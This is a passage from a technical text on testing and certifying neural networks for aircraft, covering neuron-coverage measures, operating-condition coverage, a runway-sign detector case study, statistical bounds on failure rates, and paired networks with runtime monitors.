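A code generator could also write a separate `if` for every neuron. Decision coverage would then require tests that switch each neuron on and off, which is close to the first coverage measure researchers proposed for neural networks.

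Because code coverage shows little about a network, Dmitriev and colleagues want additional activities to look for unintended functions and show that the tests are complete.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malware in PDF files and in Android apps. For most of the networks, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code, and ten inputs did so for all 15. Coverage was this high because every input passes through the same loops. The study counted lines of Python, but the same reason applies to embedded C.

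"DeepXplore: Automated Whitebox Testing of Deep Learning Systems" proposed neuron coverage as an alternative to code coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. With each layer's outputs scaled to between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, ten inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network tested. In the largest, an image classifier with 94,059 neurons, coverage was 0.3%.

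The researchers then used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their program, DeepXplore, starts from an input that three networks for the same task classify alike. It changes the input step by step until one network disagrees with the others, while also trying to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. A disagreement suggests an error, so nobody has to label the new input. In one case, darkening a road image slightly made a steering network turn towards the guard rail.

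To find out what the coverage goal contributed, Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore with and without it on 2,000 images of digits, three times:

| Run | Neuron coverage without / with the goal | Average change to the image without / with | Disagreements found without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 237.9 / 283.3 | 871 / 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 194.6 / 253.2 | 789 / 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 170.8 / 182.7 | 734 / 658 |

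The coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues still consider the result a success, because the new images differed more from the originals and many near-identical failures may have a single cause. That argument is reasonable, but the evidence for variety is weak, because the program could only brighten or darken an image and a larger change was therefore only a larger shift in brightness.

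Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, so a team could report very different figures for the same tests by changing it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured coverage on eight networks, using sets of 100 unaltered images. Average coverage was 85.6% with a threshold of 0, 22.8% with 0.2 and 1.2% with 0.75.

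Neuron coverage is nearly useless when the threshold is low. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, trained ten networks to read digits. Neuron coverage was above 90% even when they tested the networks only on images of the digit 0.

### Finer measures

*DeepGauge* (2018) introduced several measures that are harder to satisfy. Most of them start by recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data:

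| Measure | What the tests must do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Produce a value in each of k equal sections of the neuron's recorded range |
| Boundary coverage | Produce values below and above the recorded range |
| Strong activation coverage | Produce a value above the recorded range |
| Top-k coverage | Make the neuron one of the k most active in its layer |

If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and that range is divided into k = 10 sections, a test that produces 3.7 covers one of the ten sections. An output of 10.4 is above the training range, so it covers the upper boundary region.

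Boundary coverage is an awkward goal for an aircraft because it requires inputs that push neurons beyond their recorded ranges. If the training data represent the operating conditions accurately, the aircraft may well never encounter such inputs. Sun and colleagues found that they had to alter images substantially to push neurons outside those ranges.

The original evidence for the finer measures came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. According to Harel-Canada and colleagues, *DeepGauge* found that adding such examples to an existing test set raised coverage on most of its measures. But any new inputs might have raised coverage, whether or not they caused errors.

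Other coverage measures use groups of neurons instead of single neurons. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one method that sorts the outputs of a whole layer into clusters and counts how many clusters the tests reach. Another follows paths of influential neurons from layer to layer.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a measure from 2023, uses no thresholds. It measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that NLC is unsuitable as a coverage measure because adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, and adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

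NLC's inventors suggested ignoring any test that lowers the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If the team runs the 5 and −5 tests first, it keeps all four tests and ends at 62.5, but in the opposite order it ends at 100. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't tell how much testing remains.

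### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

MC/DC tests whether each condition independently affects a decision. Sun and colleagues applied this idea to neighbouring layers, treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons that feed it as its conditions. They defined four criteria, depending on whether the condition and the decision switch on or off or only change in value:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
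|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches on or off | switches on or off |
| Value-sign | changes in value | switches on or off |
| Sign-value | switches on or off | changes in value |
| Value-value | changes in value | changes in value |

The developer decides how large a change in value must be to count. In the experiments, the decision neuron's value had to at least double for sign-value coverage and grow fivefold for value-value coverage. In the condition layer, only the neuron under test may switch on or off.

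Sun and colleagues illustrate sign-sign coverage with a small network. In the table, the values are those before ReLU, and a value of exactly 0 counts as on:

| Input | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

The first condition neuron is the only condition neuron that switches, and the decision neuron switches too, so these two tests cover the pair. But the first condition neuron didn't cause the decision neuron to switch. The decision neuron adds 2 times the first neuron's output, −7 times the second's and 1 times the third's. Turning off the first neuron alone would lower the sum from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The second neuron caused the drop to −14 because its output rose from 0 to 2, although it didn't switch.

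In ordinary MC/DC, the other conditions usually keep the same values, so only the condition under test can have caused the new outcome. Sign-sign coverage lets the other neurons' values change as long as their signs don't, so it is a weaker test of independent effect than ordinary MC/DC.

The new criteria are still much more demanding than neuron coverage. An ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has 12,500 neuron pairs between its hidden layers. To cover these pairs, Sun and colleagues used an optimiser that looks for the smallest suitable change to an existing input. On their ten digit-reading networks, the generated tests covered 86.7% to 100% of the pairs under the sign-sign criterion, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the test pairs were adversarial examples. On a network that classifies small colour photographs, sign-sign coverage was above 90% and 84% of the tests were adversarial.

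Sign-sign coverage also did better in the experiment with single digits. It was low for images of 0 alone and rose roughly in line with the number of different digits in the test set. This is useful because a measure of completeness should increase when the tests cover more of the network's task.

The adversarial examples are weaker evidence. A search for small changes that switch neurons is likely to find adversarial examples anyway, so their number doesn't show that the coverage criterion helped.

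### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised this objection early, in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, but natural inputs were sparse there. They concluded that earlier successes in finding faults probably came from searching for adversarial examples rather than from high coverage.

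A year later, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale. To raise neuron coverage, they added a term that rewards more even neuron activity to two standard methods of generating adversarial examples. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test sets, with more than 200,000 images in total, for networks that read digits, classify photographs or steer a car. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative.

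Both strong correlations came from the same digit-reading network and the same attack, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the correlation for that network and attack was −0.67. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural and to push the network's answers towards a few classes.

The method explains part of the negative result. The program optimised for two goals at once, so giving more weight to neuron activity left less for fooling the network. The average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on neuron activity to 35% at the highest weight. The experiment shows that maximising neuron coverage is a poor way to find errors, but not that a test set with high coverage is worse than one with low coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

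Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided generation with attacks that follow the network's gradients in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). The coverage-guided method was less effective, according to Yang, Shi and colleagues in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

In the most careful comparison, *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and altered each in two ways. One alteration, such as writing "Htow" for "How", left the model's answer unchanged. The other, such as writing "medicwne" for "medicine", made the answer wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the second set of altered texts should raise it much more than the first.

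Averaged over all the measures, adding erroneous texts raised coverage only 0.32% more than adding harmless ones. For models of Llama 2's type, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless texts and 22.1 with the erroneous ones. For models of T5's type, it rose by 20.8 points with the harmless texts and 19.9 with the erroneous ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to help a tester.

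This supports Li and colleagues' suspicion and weakens the original evidence for the *DeepGauge* measures, because almost any new input raises coverage. Language models are very different from the small networks that applicants want to fly, so the exact figures may not apply to those networks. The method would be easy to repeat on a camera network.

Ren and colleagues also found that coverage usually rose, as expected, when the texts were more varied. It rose in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model type when the texts came from a wider range of sources or styles, and in 30 of 33 when they covered more categories. Coverage can therefore give a rough indication of variety, but a team that has already labelled its images by weather and time of day can measure variety more directly.

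Kim and colleagues object to judging coverage measures by how many faults they find, because one test that exposes a fault usually covers less of a program than a full set of ordinary tests that all pass. They are right, and DO-178C also uses coverage to check how complete the testing is, not to find faults. But neuron coverage measures do poorly at this too, because an engineer can't tell from a gap in coverage what is missing.

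Pei and colleagues illustrate how coverage could reveal a missing test with an imaginary network in which one neuron detects noses and another detects the colour red. If no test had activated both together, the team would know to try a picture of a clown. They concede in a footnote that engineers can't always match a neuron to a particular object. For a real network, a coverage report might show only that the output of neuron 31 in layer 4 never exceeded 0.75. An engineer couldn't tell from this whether the tests lack an important case, the requirements are incomplete or the neuron is unnecessary.

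### Coverage of the operating conditions

Another approach measures how well the tests cover the situations in which the network will operate, without looking at its neurons. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that measures based on a network's structure take a lot of work when developers retrain it often, because they have to measure coverage again for every version. They recommend adding measures that don't depend on the structure.

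The simplest coverage measure counts combinations of operating conditions. Suppose a network that recognises other aircraft has to work in four kinds of weather, at three times of day and at three ranges of distance. There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, and coverage is the share of them that the test images include. Ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 combinations, so a team might require only that every pair of values from different conditions appears together in at least one image. In the smaller example, 12 well-chosen images can cover all the pairs.

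A gap in this kind of coverage means that the data lacks a specific operating condition. If no image shows an aircraft in fog at dusk, the team can collect such images or exclude fog at dusk from the approved operating conditions. Engineers handle an untested line of code in the same way, by adding the missing test or removing the function.

However, one image per combination is very weak evidence. By the calculation used earlier for Level D, a team needs 59 images without an error to be 95% confident that a network is right at least 95% of the time. To have that confidence in each of the 36 combinations separately, it would need 2,124 images, all classified correctly. The list may also omit something important, such as dirt on the lens, and testing every combination on the list would not reveal the omission.

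Researchers have tried to avoid writing the list by hand. Kim and colleagues describe Input Domain Coverage, which uses a second network to compress each image into a few numbers and then counts the combinations of those numbers that the tests include. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with finding faults. But the numbers don't correspond to named features of the image, so an engineer may again be unable to say what the tests are missing.

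The strictest proposal groups inputs by which neurons they switch on and requires a test for every possible pattern. Sun and colleagues consider this intractable. Even an ACAS Xu network could have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns.

### Where coverage still helps

Ordinary code coverage remains useful for the program around the weights. If a team uses a general library that supports ten types of layer and its network needs only three, the coverage report will show that the code for the other seven never ran, and the team can remove it. The routines that prepare a camera image may also contain decisions, such as whether to reject a frame that is too dark, and coverage of those decisions means the same as it does in any other flight program.

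Applicants do not need MC/DC yet, because neither ED-324 nor EASA allows networks above Level C. Level C requires only statement coverage of the inference code, which a few tests can provide.

To assess the weights, EASA relies on evidence about the data and the network's performance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary of its guidance, the applicant must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labelled data, and verify the datasets against that definition. The applicant must also measure the network's performance on independent data that reflect the operating conditions, and show that the network remains stable when its input is slightly disturbed. ED-324's checks on the datasets and the trained model serve the same purpose, as does the FAA's demand for complete data.

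Neuron measures could help with the requirement on small disturbances. Kim and colleagues accept that even NLC can guide a program that generates tests, because such a program needs only a value it can try to increase, not a point at which to stop. The benefit seems modest. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, guidance from single-neuron measures produced slightly more adversarial examples, and the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56% as the increase.

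Tests generated in this way can expose a weakness, but a team would have to keep them separate from the images it uses to estimate the network's error rate in service. The program chose these tests because they activate unusual neurons or cause errors, so they are not a random sample of what the aircraft will encounter.

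## A runway-sign classifier: testing a network whose inputs cannot be listed

Dmitriev and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA Ames, trained a network to find airport signs in colour images of 128 by 128 pixels. They worked with MathWorks and published the case from the first requirement to the exported code. The number of possible images of this size has more than 118,000 digits, so nobody can run the network on every input the way a team can run ACAS Xu on all its rounded inputs. Evidence about what the network has learned has to come from a sample.

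### From 75 metres to 10 pixels

A forward-facing camera photographs the taxiway, and ordinary software shrinks each picture. The network draws a box around each sign and classifies it as either mandatory (red background) or information (yellow background). A standard character-recognition program then reads the text in the box. The case study covers only the network, so it provides no evidence that the system reads the text correctly.

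The Level D version announces signs to the pilot. A Level C version would warn the crew of a "do not enter" sign and brake if they didn't react, though the pilot could override it. In an aircraft that taxis by itself, the same network would be part of a Level A or B system.

The system has to find signs less than 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, with a precision of at least 95%. The team derived the network's requirements from these, but the network only has to find signs 10 to 30 pixels tall, which doesn't cover the full 75 metres. A camera that sees 20 degrees to each side covers a strip about 55 metres wide at 75 metres. Each of the 128 pixels across the image then covers 43 centimetres, so a sign one metre tall is two or three pixels tall, and it doesn't reach 10 pixels until it is about 18 metres away. The network could pass all its own tests and the system would still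 miss most of the signs it is supposed to find.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose the system's numbers arbitrarily, so this isn't a defect in a real product. But it shows a weak point in their Level D argument, in which the software requirements agree with the system requirements because they are the same text. Someone still has to translate metres into pixels, and DO-178C doesn't require a check of that step if it happens at system level.

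### Turning requirements into images

The team found no public collection of airport sign images, so it made its own with FlightGear, a flight simulator. A script placed the camera at random positions near the signs of four airports, in different weather and at different times of day. The simulator stores each sign's position, so the script could label the images automatically, at about 30 a minute. The team kept 500 of roughly 1,000 images. It used 55% for training, 15% for tuning the settings and 30% for testing. It also hand-labelled about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube.

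In black-box testing, each image needs an expected result and a rule for comparing it with the network's output. For normal images, a detection counted as correct if the class was right and the predicted box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The score was the number of correct detections divided by the number of signs. Dmitriev and colleagues call this precision, but most researchers call it recall. It doesn't penalise false detections, so a network that reported signs all over the image could score 100%.

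The robustness tests used images from outside the normal conditions, such as images taken in dim light or poor visibility, or showing objects that had text but were not signs. If an image had no sign, the network had to report nothing. If it had a sign that was hard to see, the network could either find it correctly or report nothing. A network that never reported anything would pass all of these tests. The two sets of tests partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, but a false detection in a normal image would not count against the network in either set.

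The network scored above 99% on the simulated and real images combined. According to the group's slides, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a fifth of the test images were real. The score is probably too optimistic. At first, the network did worse on the test images than on those used for tuning. The team examined the failures, corrected labels, added training images for conditions in which the network did poorly, and tested again until it passed. This is sensible engineering, but each round adapts the network to the test images, so they become a poor measure of its performance on new ones. The team also shuffled the images before dividing them, so views of the same sign could appear in both the training and the test set.

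For the Level C version, Dmitriev and colleagues wrote explicit requirements for the data:

| Condition | Values that the images must include |
|---|---|
| Airport | San Francisco, Boston, San Diego |
| Weather | fair, rain, snow, fog |
| Time of day | dawn, morning, afternoon, dusk |
| Distance to the sign | 10–12, 12–14 and 14–16 metres |
| Camera height | 1.0–1.3, 1.3–1.6 and 1.6–1.9 metres |
| Sideways offset | 0–0.7, 0.7–1.4 and 1.4–2 metres |

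These values give 1,296 combinations, more than twice the number of images in the original set. The distances stop at 16 metres, which suits the 10-pixel limit but leaves most of the required 75 metres untested. The list also omits glare and damaged signs. To add them, the team would have to decide how the network should handle, for example, a sign missing half its lettering, and then collect or simulate such images.

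A dataset can also lack images for a written requirement. In MathWorks' March 2024 talk *Incorporating Machine Learning Models into Safety-Critical Systems*, the presenter gave the example of a requirement for rotated signs. The gap appeared in a chart of the data, and the requirement's test later failed.

### The exported code

The talk also describes how MathWorks trained three versions of YOLO, a family of fast object detectors. YOLO v2 and v3 met the 95% requirement for both classes, but v4 did not. MathWorks chose v3, converted its numbers to 8-bit integers, which made it four times smaller, and generated code for a graphics processor. Precision fell slightly but stayed above 95%.

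MathWorks' accompanying example, *Verify an Airborne Deep Learning System*, reuses the network's test images to check the generated code. The code runs on the developer's computer, so the check doesn't cover an aircraft's processor. The check also compares scores, which is a weaker test than Valot and colleagues' comparison of individual outputs because two programs can have the same score and fail on different images.

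### What n successful tests prove

The calculation that gave 59 images for a 95% requirement has a simple general form. If a network fails on a fraction p of the images it will meet, it passes n independent, randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np = ln 20, or about 3. After n tests without a failure, the team can therefore be 95% confident that:

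p ≤ 3/n

One failure raises the numerator from 3 to 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. If the sign detector's test set had 250 images and the network got two wrong, the upper limit would be 6.3/250, or about 2.5%. That is well within the 5% the requirement allows, so there were enough images for Level D, but there are doubts about how the team chose and used them.

Much lower failure rates need far more images:

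| Failure rate to be shown | Tests without a failure | Time to produce the images at 30 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 100 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 7 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 2 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 190 years |

A team could speed up testing with more computers, but simulated images are evidence only if the network behaves the same way on real ones. The unit of the failure rate also depends on what counts as one test. To show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour directly, a team would need three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

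### Video frames and rare conditions

A camera that takes ten pictures a second can collect 300,000 images in less than nine hours, but those images would not all be independent. A minute of taxiing towards one sign gives 600 pictures of the same sign in the same light. If the sun behind the sign hides it in one frame, it probably hides it in the next.

If r is the correlation between failures on two frames of the same sequence, and each sequence has m frames, then n frames are worth roughly this many independent ones:

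n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 100 sequences of 600 frames and a correlation of only 0.1 between frames in the same sequence, the 60,000 frames give as much information as about 985 independent ones. If there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.3% instead of 0.005%. A team that has seen no failures can't measure the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count each sequence as one test, which gives a limit of 3%.

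*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same problem for a system that looks for other aircraft. The report comes from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, the company behind PilotEye. It distinguishes isolated errors, which may vanish when a single pixel changes, so that the next frame is probably fine, from errors caused by too little training data or a hard scene, which tend to last. In one of its examples, a network consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters.

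The distinction matters because Daedalean's system passes the network's detections to a conventional tracking program, which combines them over several frames. If the network misses an aircraft in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing it in five consecutive frames is 10⁻⁵. If all the misses come from aircraft against a dark hillside, that probability could be close to 10%.

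The limit of 3/n also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. Suppose 1% of the images show snow, and the network fails on all of those and no others. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but it would fail every time at a snow-covered airport. Gariel and colleagues therefore want separate limits for particular situations. They would accept more errors in rare and less dangerous conditions, but not, for example, when another aircraft is very close.

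### Two networks and a monitor

The paired networks and monitor of the Level C version follow a method from Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, which combines redundancy with extra checks specific to machine learning. The requirements call for different designs, data, programming languages, hardware, developers and testers. The two networks in the demonstration were:

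| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Layers in the main part | 19 | 50 |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear | X-Plane, another flight simulator |
| Reported precision | above 99% | 100% |

The monitor forwards the first network's answer if both networks report the same class and their boxes share at least 32% of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by half its width, share 33% and so meet the overlap threshold.

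Dmitriev and colleagues chose this threshold so that the system would give an answer on more than 95% of the FlightGear test images. Meeting this availability requirement doesn't show how often both networks are wrong in the same way, which determines whether a wrong answer gets through.

The monitor also protects against only some failures. If one network misclassifies an advertisement as a "do not enter" sign, the other will probably classify it differently, and the aircraft won't brake unnecessarily. But the monitor also marks the output as invalid when one network misses a real sign, so the system can't brake on it. Requiring the networks to agree makes false alarms rarer but missed signs more common. Missed signs are the more dangerous failure for a braking system, so the crew needs a clear warning whenever the output is invalid.

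### When both networks fail together

If each network fails on one image in a thousand, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that both fail on one in a million. This is correct only if the failures are independent. In general, for two networks with the same failure rate p and a correlation ρ between their failures:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10⁻³ and ρ = 0.1, the result is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the figure for independent failures.

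A correlation of this size can arise even if neither network influences the other. Suppose 1% of images are hard, perhaps because of fog or a low sun. Each network fails on 10% of the hard images and none of the easy ones, so its overall failure rate is 10⁻³. If the failures on hard images are independent, both networks fail on 10% × 10% × 1% of all images, which is 10⁻⁴.

Both of the sign detector's networks receive pictures from the same camera, so a dirty lens affects both. Different designs and programming languages can prevent shared programming mistakes, but they can't restore a sign that the camera didn't record. Separate simulators help, but both data sets would omit damaged signs if they were based on the same list of conditions and that list left them out.

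Dmitriev and colleagues report neither a failure rate for the pair of networks nor a correlation between their errors. The average overlap of 0.66 between the boxes measures how well the networks agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. Each network made so few errors in its own tests that a few hundred images could hardly have revealed a correlation. If each network fails at a rate of 10⁻³, 100,000 independent images should contain about ten joint failures when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.1, but only 0.1 on average when the failures are independent. An experiment of that size is feasible and would be the most useful addition to the case.

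The group showed that it could train two different networks, build the monitor and tie the images to written conditions. It argued, but did not show, that the pair is safe enough for Level C. It also didn't test the networks on different hardware, although its own requirements call for it. Christensen and colleagues cite the classifier as evidence that machine learning is compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C. Their claim is fair as far as the objectives go, provided an authority accepts the architecture as a justification for the five objectives the group couldn't meet directly.

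The version in the MathWorks talk is weaker because it pairs YOLO v2 with YOLO v3. The two networks come from the same family and the same software, and they agreed on every image shown.

A check that doesn't depend on the camera would be more convincing. Cima and colleagues describe an experimental taxiing system in which a network finds the runway's centreline. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far to one side, or if the result from a conventional image-processing program differs from the network's. Fog doesn't affect satellite navigation. A sign reader could similarly compare its answer with a map of the airport's signs.

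### Two statistical proposals

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by engineers at Xwing and a researcher at Stanford, tries to estimate a failure rate without hundreds of thousands of flights. Its example is a Level C network that finds the runway during an approach and may miss it at most once in 10,000 approaches. The engineers kept all images from each landing together when they divided the data. They also proposed that a separate certification team hold the test images so that developers couldn't tune the network to them.

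The test set has 3,488 real images, but they come from only nine flights. Showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ directly would take 30,000 approaches without a failure, so the engineers turned to simulation. Their algorithm chooses which conditions to simulate, concentrating on the border between success and failure. It then fits a surface that predicts failure for the conditions it did not simulate, and weights each condition by how often it is expected to occur.

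In the example, only the distance to the runway and the angle of approach vary. The engineers stopped after 33 rounds and estimated a failure rate of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the limit. They stopped early on purpose to show what an applicant could do next, such as switching the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

Choosing tests this way is far more efficient than random sampling, but the result depends on the simulator and the fitted surface. Unlike Zakrzewski's bounds for the fuel gauge, this surface has no proven limit on what could happen between tested points. It also can't reveal a failure caused by something outside the chosen conditions, such as worn runway markings.

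*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) asks the regulator to fix two things in advance, an acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the network must withstand. The developer then tests the network in four steps:

1. Draw random images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Disturb each one many times, for example with glare or sensor noise, and record the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer.
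3. Fit a normal distribution to those scores, after a transformation if necessary, and calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

The third step can estimate a very small probability from few tests, but only by extrapolation. In a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score about six standard deviations from the mean, while a few thousand samples rarely include one beyond four. Scores that appear normally distributed near the mean may not follow that distribution so far out. In a comparison with exact calculations on ACAS Xu networks, the estimates were within 1%. That accuracy is impressive for ordinary error rates, but the comparison can't validate an estimate of one in a billion.

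The margin in the fourth step comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n random results can stray from the true average. For a margin t at 99% confidence, it requires:

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

The proposal's example is a car's emergency braking system with a permitted failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even if each image counted as a whole hour of operation, a margin of 10⁻⁹ would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Direct testing without a failure would require 4.6 billion images at the same confidence. This difficulty isn't apparent in the example because it contains no measured results.

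A more basic problem is that the method starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians that the network misses even without any disturbance. The final number measures how stable the network's correct answers are, and the overall failure rate could be much higher. The 2023 method is closer to what an aircraft applicant needs, since it samples operating conditions and counts every failure. The 2026 proposal's best idea is to make the regulator state the acceptable rate before testing begins.

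### Recognising unfamiliar images in flight

Test results don't cover images unlike those in the sample, so several teams add a program that checks for such images in flight. The simplest kind checks known conditions, such as altitude and time of day. Cima and colleagues also suggest measuring the brightness, contrast and texture of each image or parts of it. Correcting an image's brightness first can hide a problem, because a very dark image still lacks detail after brightening.

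Other methods compress the image to a few numbers and check whether they resemble those from the training images. For instance, a network called an autoencoder compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Unusual numbers mean that the image is unusual, but all these methods lose information, so they can miss an unusual image whose numbers look ordinary.

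MathWorks tried a method that builds histograms of the values inside one layer of the sign detector. The training images included fog but no smog. When the presenter added smog, the program flagged most of the images as unfamiliar, and a lamp in the simulation turned red.

The benefit is clearest in Cima and colleagues' hazard analysis of the system that warns pilots of other aircraft. If the system stops working and alerts the crew, the failure is minor, because they know to watch for other aircraft themselves. If it stops working without alerting them while another aircraft is on a collision course, the failure is hazardous. Detecting unfamiliar images can turn some hazardous failures into minor ones.

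A detector for unfamiliar images can't catch all of the network's failures. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the network fails on every such image, and the detector catches 95% of them. Failures then get through on 5 images in 100,000, which is five times a limit of 10⁻⁵. The 95% is also hard to establish, because a team can test the detector only on the kinds of unfamiliar image it has thought of. The detector also gives no warning when the network makes a mistake on an image that looks familiar.

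Cima and colleagues argue that the network's own quality matters even when a monitor checks it. A monitor that could tell whether the network had missed an aircraft would have to detect the aircraft itself, and would then be as hard to certify as the network. The aircraft carrying the network also needs a safe response to an alarm. Braking may work on a taxiway, but an aircraft stopped on an active runway is a hazard. Even a perfect monitor would only report the network's failures, without making them less frequent.
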